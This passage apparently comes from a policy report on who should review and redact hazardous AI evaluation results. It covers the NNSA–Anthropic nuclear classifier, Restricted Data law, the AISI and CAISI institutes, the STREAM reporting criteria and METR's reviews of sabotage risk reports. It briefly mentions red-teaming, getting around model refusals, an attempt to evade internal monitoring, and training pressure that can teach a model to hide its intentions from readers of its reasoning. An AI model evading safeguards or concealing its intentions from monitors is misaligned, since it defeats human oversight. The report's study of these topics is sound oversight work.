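Unlike an attack with a biological weapon, each case is likely to harm only one person or a few, but causing that harm may take no laboratory or training, and the reader may be the victim. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A board of security specialists who asked only what a skilled attacker could learn from a paper would overlook readers at risk of suicide. For such studies, the board should include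 psychiatrists and emergency doctors, and ideally someone who works on suicide prevention.

The argument that the facts are already public is also weaker here. Someone in a crisis may act within minutes, so even a small obstacle or delay can save a life. A paper that gathers scattered facts in one place removes some of that delay. The World Health Organization advises journalists not to describe suicide methods in detail, even though many readers could find them elsewhere. Researchers who write up a self-harm study could follow the same rule without waiting for a board.

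In its work on self-harm and harm to others, OpenAI found that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages, so a reviewer who reads only excerpts of a transcript may miss them. Transcripts of real conversations also raise a privacy problem. The Oxford trial avoided it by having participants play fictional patients, but a study of genuine crises could not. The board has to check for dangerous instructions as well as identifying details, because removing names protects only the people in the transcripts.

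### Data monitoring committees

The committees that monitor clinical trials are a closer model for a hazard board than the panels that grade chatbots. In a blinded drug trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug. If the drug is killing people, the investigators may not notice, because they don't see the results for each group. Many large trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of clinicians and at least one statistician, that examines the results by group while the trial is running.

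A written charter sets out who belongs to the committee, when it meets, what it sees and how it reaches decisions. The investigators can usually attend an open session on matters such as recruitment. The members then discuss the group results in a closed session. Afterwards they recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, generally without revealing the figures behind their advice. The sponsor makes the final decision.

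The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why this matters. It tested drugs that doctors were already prescribing to heart attack survivors in the hope of preventing sudden death. In 1989 its monitoring board found that more patients had died on two of the drugs than on a placebo, and the investigators stopped giving them.

Committees also need safeguards against mistaking chance differences for real effects. If a drug has no effect and a committee tests for a difference five times at the usual 5% threshold, it has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. The charter or trial protocol can therefore set stricter thresholds for early checks. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common method, calls for stopping the trial at the first of five checks only if chance alone would produce so large a difference at most about five times in a million. The threshold rises to about 4% by the last check.

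### What a hazard board could borrow

| Feature of a monitoring committee | Would it suit a hazard board? |
|---|---|
| Members have no role in the study and no stake in its result | Yes |
| A charter fixes the procedure in advance | Yes, including the voting rule and a deadline for each decision |
| Open and closed sessions | Yes; the study team answers questions, then leaves |
| Members see results that the investigators can't | Only partly, because the study team already holds the hazardous files |
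| Statistical limits for stopping | Useful during a trial, but not for deciding on publication |
| Secrecy normally ends with the trial | No; some files may stay dangerous for decades |

The charter would be the most valuable of these. If Active Site's board had published one before the trial, readers would know how the board decided to authorize publication.

The power to recommend stopping a study could also carry over to information hazard boards. In the overdose study, for instance, the board might read a random sample of 50 transcripts early in the trial and recommend a pause if any contained dangerous instructions. If 5% of all transcripts did, the sample would have about a 92% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A pause would protect the remaining participants and limit how much hazardous material the study created. An IRB could ask for such checks too, but only to protect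 the participants.

Monitoring committees hide interim results from investigators to keep the trial unbiased. A hazard board could instead hide the results from its own members at first. They would judge the rubric and protocol without knowing whether the AI had helped anyone, so that no member could restrict these documents because the result embarrassed the developer. They would see the results only when deciding whether to restrict the results themselves. Transcripts would often reveal the outcome, so the board would have to review them at this later stage.

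A hazard board can't use statistical limits for publication decisions because it would have almost no data on the consequences. A monitoring committee counts deaths in each group and can check the counts again at its next meeting. After a paper appears, nobody can count the readers who misused it, and a board that withholds a transcript never learns whether it prevented any harm. Hazard boards would learn from experience much more slowly than monitoring committees.

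A hazard board's secrecy would also be harder to check. Once a drug trial ends, the investigators normally see the results by group and can publish them, so other scientists can judge whether the committee was right to stop or continue the trial. If a hazard board restricts a file indefinitely, the evidence for its decision stays restricted too, and an outsider would have to read the file to tell whether the board had made a mistake.

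Many clinical trials have no monitoring committee, because the treatment is low-risk or the study is short. Similarly, a medical uplift study on gallstones and hay fever could go ahead under ordinary ethics review, and only studies likely to produce details about overdose, poisoning, self-harm or drug misuse would need a hazard board.

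## Nuclear evaluations and government security reviewers

US law leaves an advisory board almost nothing to decide about nuclear weapons information, because government officials already control what anyone may reveal about how the weapons work. Anthropic had to work within that system when it wanted to find out whether its models could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

### Tests that Anthropic couldn't run itself

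In April 2024, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning they tried to draw dangerous information out of it. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in one, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

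After a year of testing, Anthropic and NNSA began to build a safeguard. In August 2025 they announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. As Anthropic describes the work, NNSA first listed signs that distinguish talk about developing weapons from talk about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated artificial test prompts from NNSA's examples. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of test prompts at more than 300. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the test.

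The artificial prompts let NNSA and Anthropic work together even though NNSA couldn't share its classified knowledge and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

| Material | Who wrote or judged it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team questions and Claude's answers | NNSA | NNSA; Anthropic received a summary |
| List of warning signs | NNSA | NNSA and Anthropic |
| Test prompts | Anthropic, from NNSA's examples | NNSA and Anthropic |
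| Correct labels for the prompts | Anthropic proposed them, NNSA confirmed them | NNSA and Anthropic |
| The classifier's overall scores | Anthropic | Everyone |

The arrangement in the first row is the most secretive. According to the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran no nuclear evaluations of its own and didn't publish NNSA's results. NNSA gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance, so Anthropic could learn that a model had a problem without learning which answer was dangerous.

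In the published results, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% correctly overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful (the 3.8% labelled wrongly overall, divided by the 5.2% of harmful prompts missed), so about 80 of 300 prompts would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts would make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in 20, so zero false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems.

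False alarms matter because nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear subjects is innocent. Suppose 100 conversations in 100,000 are harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of them, but with a false alarm rate of 1% it would also flag 999 harmless ones. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged conversations about events in the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was on.

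Another limit is that NNSA presumably left off the list anything too secret to share with a private company. Test prompts based on the list would have the same gaps, so the classifier could score 94.8% and still miss the most sensitive topics. Outsiders can't check this, because only NNSA would know what was missing and it could hardly disclose it.

### Secret from the moment it exists

The law behind this arrangement is the Atomic Energy Act, which creates a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Congress established the category in 1946, when it moved the bomb programme from the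 Army to a civilian commission but kept the strict wartime controls, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*.

Ordinarily, an official classifies information by reviewing what the government owns or controls and marking it secret, but Restricted Data needs no such decision. The reference article *Restricted Data* explains that some people read the Atomic Energy Act to mean that nuclear weapons information is "born classified", even if no government agency created it, because the definition says "all data".

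On that reading, an uplift study could produce state secrets by accident. Suppose a university gave 40 physics students a chatbot and asked them to work out how part of a weapon functions. If one student got an essential point right, the student's notes, the chat transcript and the marking rubric could all be Restricted Data, even if nobody had seen a classified document. A publication board couldn't lawfully release the files, and a private custodian like the one that holds Microsoft's protein data probably couldn't keep them.

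The Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, was a US government study similar to an AI uplift study. A weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. The released report includes that conclusion, but officials removed large sections of technical content.

The Atomic Energy Act, as published on GovInfo, requires the Atomic Energy Commission to continuously review Restricted Data and determine what it can release "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The Energy Department has since inherited that duty, and outside scientists have no vote on what is released. For data mainly about the military use of atomic weapons, the Defense Department must also agree, and the president decides if the two departments can't.

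### The magazine that printed the H-bomb article

The best-known court test of the rule came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret", an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced his account together from public sources and interviews. The government invoked the Atomic Energy Act to block publication.

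On 9 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred the magazine from publishing any Restricted Data in the article. He granted a longer-lasting preliminary injunction on 28 March in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979). American courts very rarely block a story before publication, and Middle Tennessee State University's (MTSU) encyclopedia of free speech law describes the case as one of the few exceptions.

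The magazine's lawyers conceded that press freedom has limits. They argued that this article did not threaten "immediate, direct, and irreparable harm", the standard they thought the government had to meet, according to The Progressive. They also said the information was already public. But Warren concluded that the article contained ideas essential to the weapon that he could not find in public sources, and he thought people could debate nuclear policy without them. The US biosecurity board proposed much the same compromise for bird flu in 2011, but in this case one judge without scientific training had to choose between rival experts' statements.

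The defence lawyers accepted security clearances so that they could read the government's secret filings. Morland and the magazine's editors refused clearances, which would have restricted what they could write later, so they could not read the whole case against them.

In September 1979, while the appeal was pending, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had followed the dispute, that contained much of the same information as the magazine's article. The government dropped its case because it no longer had a secret to protect. The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October without deciding it (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine ran the article in November.

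The court therefore never decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own deductions secret. A company that writes its own nuclear test questions takes a legal risk that nobody can measure, which is one good reason to let NNSA write them. The lawsuit was also an attention hazard, because it turned an article in a small magazine into national news, and the publicity led to Hansen's letter.

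### Why biology is different

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Officials can classify work that the government owns or pays for, and export rules cover some technical details, but a virologist's discovery isn't automatically secret. A directive that President Reagan signed in 1985 keeps federally funded basic research open as far as possible and makes classification the way to restrict any exceptions. The bird flu papers were unclassified, so the government could only ask the journals to redact them.

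There are practical reasons for the difference. Hardly any civilians need to know how a hydrogen bomb works, while thousands of laboratories need to know how viruses spread. Governments can also guard plutonium, so nuclear secrecy adds to a physical barrier, but many dangerous pathogens exist in nature.

Expert A's proposal pairs bioterrorism tasks with national security advisors, but the nuclear case is a poor model for that pairing. Most nuclear weapons experts work for the government or its laboratories, and only people with the right clearance may lawfully read a transcript that contains Restricted Data. Security officials can contribute what they know about attackers to a biology review, but letting them decide alone would exclude most of the people who best understand the protocols, since they work mainly in universities and companies.

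### What the British and American institutes disclose

Two government institutes test AI models for biological and chemical risks: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) reports that both treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. Neither institute has an outside board that decides what to publish.

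AISI has tended to publish findings and hold back the material behind them. In May 2024 it reported that several models answered more than 600 questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctoral training. It kept the questions secret and identified the five models it had tested by colour instead of name. Hiding the names keeps attackers from learning which model is most useful, but it also spares the developers some embarrassment, and readers can't tell which reason mattered more.

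In December 2025 the institute reported that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus, compared with the internet alone. It didn't release the protocols. A cautious board would have decided roughly the same, since governments can learn about the risk from the ratio without the release of protocols that could help an attacker.

AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work that began as consultation and grew into continuing access to the company's systems at several stages of development.

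CAISI has similar agreements with five developers. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

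This gives CAISI better access than almost any university team could get. But NIST's announcement describes no procedure for deciding what can be published, and within weeks nothing new was available to the public.

### How the American centre stopped publishing

In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on AI models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of them, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed by Gizmodo. The centre was to keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

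Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, asking them to let the research be published "to the extent possible", according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and noted that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws through its work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

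Khanna's example is good evidence that secrecy tends to spread. A finding that a chatbot repeats government propaganda can't help anyone build a weapon, yet it disappeared along with everything else. Information about the testing also became harder to find. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website on the three new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but hadn't released the text by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

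Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. Developers may choose to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order sets no criteria, deadline or appeal process for this. It gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the final "determination". It is unclear whether that covers only which models count as advanced or also who may see the results, though Budd's letter assumes it covers both.

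Classifying these hacking tests is easier to defend than silencing CAISI altogether, because a list of unpatched flaws in government computers is plainly hazardous. The order's benchmarking process doesn't cover biology or chemistry, so it includes no rule for deciding which results in those fields to release.

The centre's independence has also weakened. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an order, announced in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing *The Information*, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Cairncross and the science adviser. The official who helped to stop the reports would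 then supervise some of the people who write them.

By November the centre had no permanent leader. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared that officials could alter or mute its findings to please technology companies, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money.

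### What clearances buy

Government reviewers can still do things that an ordinary board can't, such as judge how likely misuse is. Suppose a board is split over a scoring rubric because nobody knows whether any group is seriously attempting the procedure it describes. An intelligence officer may know that one group bought the equipment last year. A civilian panel would have to guess, and its guess might decide the vote.

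Government reviewers also have secure facilities where specialists can ask about the dangerous task directly, while researchers outside government usually have to use a harmless stand-in. Handling the answers takes infrastructure that few universities could afford. NNSA (2026) counted the launch of a cloud system for secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services, as a significant milestone.

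Reviewers with clearances give up some of their freedom to speak in return for this access. They sign secrecy agreements that last for life and may have to submit their later writing for official review. Michael Osterholm could complain publicly about the agenda of the 2012 bird flu meeting, but a reviewer who objected to a classified decision might not be allowed to explain why. Foreign citizens rarely qualify for clearances, which would exclude many good virologists from an American panel. JASON, a group of academics who have advised the US government since 1960, shows that university scientists can hold clearances and keep their jobs, but many of its reports are also secret.

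Secrecy can also fail in a way that leaves the public worse informed. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that an Anthropic model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed the claim to the general who runs the NSA. An official later told reporters that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Finding a weakness is much less than breaking in. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment, so outsiders could not tell which description was accurate, how many systems the test covered or how much help the model had. Attackers could gather from these accounts that an attempt might be worthwhile, while defenders elsewhere got almost no information they could use.

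A short unclassified summary could have fixed most of this without naming any flaws. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that the public should have verifiable evidence for AI's high-stakes outputs, rather than having to trust institutions. For biological tests, an institute could publish the number of participants, the time allowed and the size of the effect, and let a few cleared scientists from outside the government check the rest. It could also set a date for reviewing each restriction, as the Atomic Energy Act already loosely requires for nuclear data.

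Officials are not neutral judges of a developer either, since a government in dispute with a company has reasons to publicize an alarming result or withhold a reassuring one. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, and *Transformer* attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June the administration ordered the company to keep foreign nationals away from its newest models.

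### The companies' own security councils

Developers have also recruited former officials. In August 2025 Anthropic formed a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, whose members included two former heads of NNSA, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, along with former senators and a former deputy director of the CIA. Their backgrounds are close to those of the "national security advisors" Expert A had in mind, but Anthropic asked them to help it find uses for AI in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis and build partnerships with government, not to review studies for information hazards.

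In 2024, OpenAI instead appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former NSA director, to its board and its safety and security committee. The committee can delay a model's release, which gives it more power than an advisory council. But its members are OpenAI's own directors, and their task is to oversee model safety, not to edit research papers.

A developer that wanted a publication board could recruit from the same group. Former officials would bring useful experience, but they remain bound by their secrecy agreements. A member who recognized classified information in a draft might be unable to tell the company which sentence contained it.

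## Redacted safety reports and the outsiders who read the full versions

Most public evidence about dangerous AI capabilities comes from developers, usually in a report that accompanies a new model, and the developers decide what to leave out. Since 2025, some developers have let outsiders read fuller versions and comment publicly on the gaps, which is part of what a publication board would do. These outsiders can criticize a redaction but cannot overrule it.

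### What STREAM asks developers to report

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 for reports on chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria in six areas.

| Area | Criteria | Examples of what a developer should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the model and how; a sample question; which scores would cause concern |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions; who wrote the answer key; how often graders agreed |
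| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested; which safeguards were on; how testers tried to get its best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical and best scores; their uncertainty; the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did and under what conditions, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The conclusion; what evidence would have changed it; how long staff had to consider the results before release |

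Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives. For example, some apply only if people grade the answers and others only if an AI model does. A multiple-choice test with a human comparison has to meet 20 criteria.

A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets, half a point for each it meets only minimally, and nothing for the rest. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully meets every criterion, so even 19.5 out of 20 is not enough. The score measures only how well the developer described the test, so a poor test can get full marks if it is described perfectly.

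McCaslin and colleagues tried the scoring on several existing reports to improve the wording of the criteria, and five people graded two of the reports to check whether different readers would give similar marks. The graded report they show as an illustration is invented, so readers can't use it to learn which developer discloses the most.

Details about how a model was tested can change how outsiders should interpret its scores. OpenAI changed a public test of laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions before using it on its o3 model. That may have made the test better, but outsiders can't interpret the score unless OpenAI explains the change. In two other tests, o1 scored higher with its safety measures in place than without them, so a developer that reported only the scores without safeguards would have understated what the model could do. Publishing either detail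 would give an attacker almost no help.

### How STREAM handles hazardous details

Developers can leave out hazardous details without losing marks if they confirm in the report that they gave those details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute. That party must also provide an attestation, McCaslin and colleagues' term for a statement about the details. Developers can use the same procedure for proprietary methods.

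McCaslin and colleagues also show how to describe redacted material usefully. In their invented example, the developer removes the name of a pathogen and the steps of a procedure from a sample question and answer. The developer still states that the missing passage had four steps and was about 600 words long, and that the question was of roughly average difficulty for the test. These details let readers judge how demanding the task was without learning how to do it.

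The attestation is less well defined. McCaslin and colleagues say only that it should be relevant to the missing information, so an institute could meet that standard by confirming that it had received a file. A reader would learn much more if the institute also stated whether the material was hazardous and whether it would change anyone's view of the model.

Finding someone to write the attestation has become harder in the United States. In June 2026, White House officials told the government's testing centre to stop publishing its reports on AI models, so a developer can no longer count on it for even a short public statement. The British institute could still provide one, as could a private evaluator with the right expertise.

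### Advice on reporting uplift studies

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that STREAM's scoring excludes trials with human participants. McCaslin and colleagues give provisional advice on reporting such trials in the same appendix where they suggest an advisory board.

Most of the advice concerns facts that an attacker doesn't need. Researchers should report how they chose the task, what they meant by a "novice", how they recruited participants and what the study was large enough to detect. They should also describe how they kept the control group away from AI, and which models and training the AI group received.

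These facts can change what a result means. A company that recruits its own employees may get participants who are more technically skilled than many attackers and who help one another. Search engines increasingly include AI-written answers, so an "internet only" control group may get help from AI anyway. In a shared laboratory, one person can contaminate equipment and ruin the next person's samples. Participants may also use the AI poorly, for instance because they don't realize they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment.

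The advice on safeguards is harder to follow safely. Readers need to know whether the models refused dangerous requests during the trial, but describing exactly how the researchers got around the refusals would help attackers. For tests without human participants, McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit such methods if at least one third party has seen them. The same rule would work for an uplift study.

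### METR reads the full version

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a redacted report on its new safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Redacting such a report is reasonable because a full description of a filter can help people evade it. But readers of the redacted version can't tell whether a missing passage would help an attacker or reveal that the filter often fails.

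Later that year, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, both the full and redacted versions of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. The report concluded that there was very little risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used four tests, which a publication board could adopt with few changes.

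| Test | What METR considered | What it found in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information was missing, and how much | Small cuts, mostly about how Anthropic trains its models, all marked where they occurred |
| Justification | Whether the stated reasons were true | The cuts did concern misuse risks or commercially sensitive information |
| Balance | Whether the company's interests outweighed the public's | Yes; publishing the details would have brought little benefit or done harm |
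| Materiality | Whether the missing information affected METR's disagreements with the report | Only the details comparing Opus 4 and 4.1 with earlier models mattered to its assessment |

The materiality test led METR to recommend a summary of the redacted evidence, because METR thought readers needed some account of how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between models. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had shared an estimate of the increase in computing power, along with some details of how the two newest models differed, but it did not publish the estimate itself.

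METR also found a problem by asking for evidence that wasn't in the report. Anthropic had told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions from people who read its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Someone who had checked only the redacted passages would probably have missed this.

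METR did its review under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the review before publication. METR understood the check as a way to catch leaks of confidential information, and says Anthropic changed nothing. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its list of safety questions. It had wanted to compare the answers with the accounts of employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one such employee by the time it published.

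Later reviews were more critical of the evidence than of the redactions. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but objected that Anthropic had relied mainly on a small staff survey to show the limits of what the model could do on its own. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another report's section on automated research. It called the report's evidence inadequate but again accepted the conclusion, based partly on its own tests and on what had happened since the model's release.

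All of this is good evidence that an outsider can read a confidential report and publicly disagree with the company that wrote it. It is weaker evidence about biological hazards, because none of these reviews covered them. Anthropic's August 2026 report has separate chapters on chemical and biological weapons, but METR's list of publications includes reviews of only the parts on misaligned AI and automated research. METR specializes in what AI systems can do on their own, so it would need help from virologists to judge whether a redacted paragraph about a virus is dangerous.

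### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, commits the company to publishing regular risk reports online. It allows some redactions to protect sensitive details such as training methods and the organizations Anthropic works with. Anthropic says it aims to have independent outsiders review the reports. Its plans are firmer for models that could automate the work of its research staff. For these, it plans to include at least one reviewer who is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested".

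In a February announcement quoted by AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic said that reports should appear every three to six months and that outside reviewers would get "unredacted or minimally-redacted access". The word "minimally" allows the company to withhold some material even from reviewers. A reviewer who receives a redacted version should say so publicly, since readers will otherwise assume that the reviewer has seen everything.

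Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but since April 2026 it has shared some of that power. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, can now request an outside review and must approve the reviewer, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). This is better than leaving the choice to the managers whose work is under review. But the trust is still part of the company's governance, and its new powers don't include ordering Anthropic to restore a redacted passage.

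GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic can also amend the policy, and did so four times between April and July 2026.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI publishes its results in system cards. McCaslin and colleagues quote a statement in which the company promises to include the scope of its testing, the results for each risk category it tracks, and its reasons for releasing a model. Google DeepMind publishes model cards and, for some models, a separate report on severe risks.

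Outsiders have worked with OpenAI under restrictions similar to those at Anthropic. OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 report on one of its models, apparently GPT-5, before publication. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what the public version left out, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some details of OpenAI's answers to METR's safety questions. Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and thought a company check was reasonable for a public report that METR had not intended as a "robust formal oversight artifact". A publication board would be formal oversight, so by that reasoning it should not let the developer approve its text.

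The best comparison between companies comes from the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which applied the same terms to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR non-public evidence about the AI agents it uses internally. According to a summary by METR, each could decide which of its evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. The report states at the start that, except where noted, no further redacted information from any of the four was important to its conclusions.

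A board for uplift studies could copy that sentence almost word for word. It is two lines long, reveals nothing hazardous, and lets readers know whether the redactions matter. The pilot also shows that Google and OpenAI will accept such a statement from an outsider, at least about AI agents.

Outside that pilot, Anthropic has gone furthest in having its own reports reviewed. METR's list of publications includes a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a three-week attempt to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring, but no review of an OpenAI or Google risk report. Other groups test whether a model's capabilities pose biological risks, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't normally comment on what a developer has cut from its own report.

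### The law in California and Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, though they can comply by saying that none were.

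The law allows redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must keep the full text for five years.

Nobody outside the company has to approve a redaction, or even read the missing text. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the stored unredacted text could then become evidence. This threat gives a developer some reason to be honest, but it helps only if somebody suspects a problem. Employees are the most likely to suspect one, and the law protects those who report violations.

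The law also doesn't necessarily cover every redacted safety report. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, so the state's redaction rules may not apply to passages it removes from its voluntary risk reports.

Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta refused. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company gives the EU's AI Office a full report on each model that poses systemic risk, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company also publishes a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove from it commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

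The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The Code gives these evaluators no role in deciding what the public summary leaves out.

| Arrangement | Who outside the company reads the full version | What the public learns about the gaps | Must an outsider approve them? |
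|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | An independent party, for the withheld details | That party's attestation | No |
| Anthropic's policy | A reviewer, for some reports | The reviewer's published comments | No |
| SB 53 | Nobody, unless the state investigates | The kind of information removed, and the reason | No |
| EU Code | The AI Office | Possibly very little, since the public version is a summary | No |

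The European arrangement offers the strongest check, because an official can compare the summary with the full report without waiting for a complaint. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law against these companies since August 2026. Californians, however, may learn more about each omission. A good rule for uplift studies would combine the two approaches by giving an outside reader the full text and the public a labelled list of what is missing.

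### When a safety label hides something else

A developer that wants to hide an embarrassing result about biological weapons can easily claim that publishing it would be dangerous. SB 53 does not allow developers to redact information to avoid embarrassment, but the public can't tell whether a developer has done so.

The best evidence on how accurately a developer labels its redactions comes from METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had redacted five passages, labelling four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security". It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

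These are small faults, and METR judged that publishing any of the five in full would not have significantly improved public understanding of the risk. But even a company that had invited scrutiny used labels that were slightly too narrow, and readers couldn't have found this out without a reviewer. Five passages from one company are also too few to show how developers behave when nobody is checking.

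Developers sometimes publish embarrassing facts about their biological safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that contractors had held about 133 million conversations with its models while the bioweapons filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company admitted that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

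Anthropic searched the conversations with another of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clear misuse. The disclosure counts in the company's favour, since it could have claimed that describing a weakness in its safeguards was itself a hazard. Outsiders still have to trust the search, because they can't see which conversations the model failed to flag.

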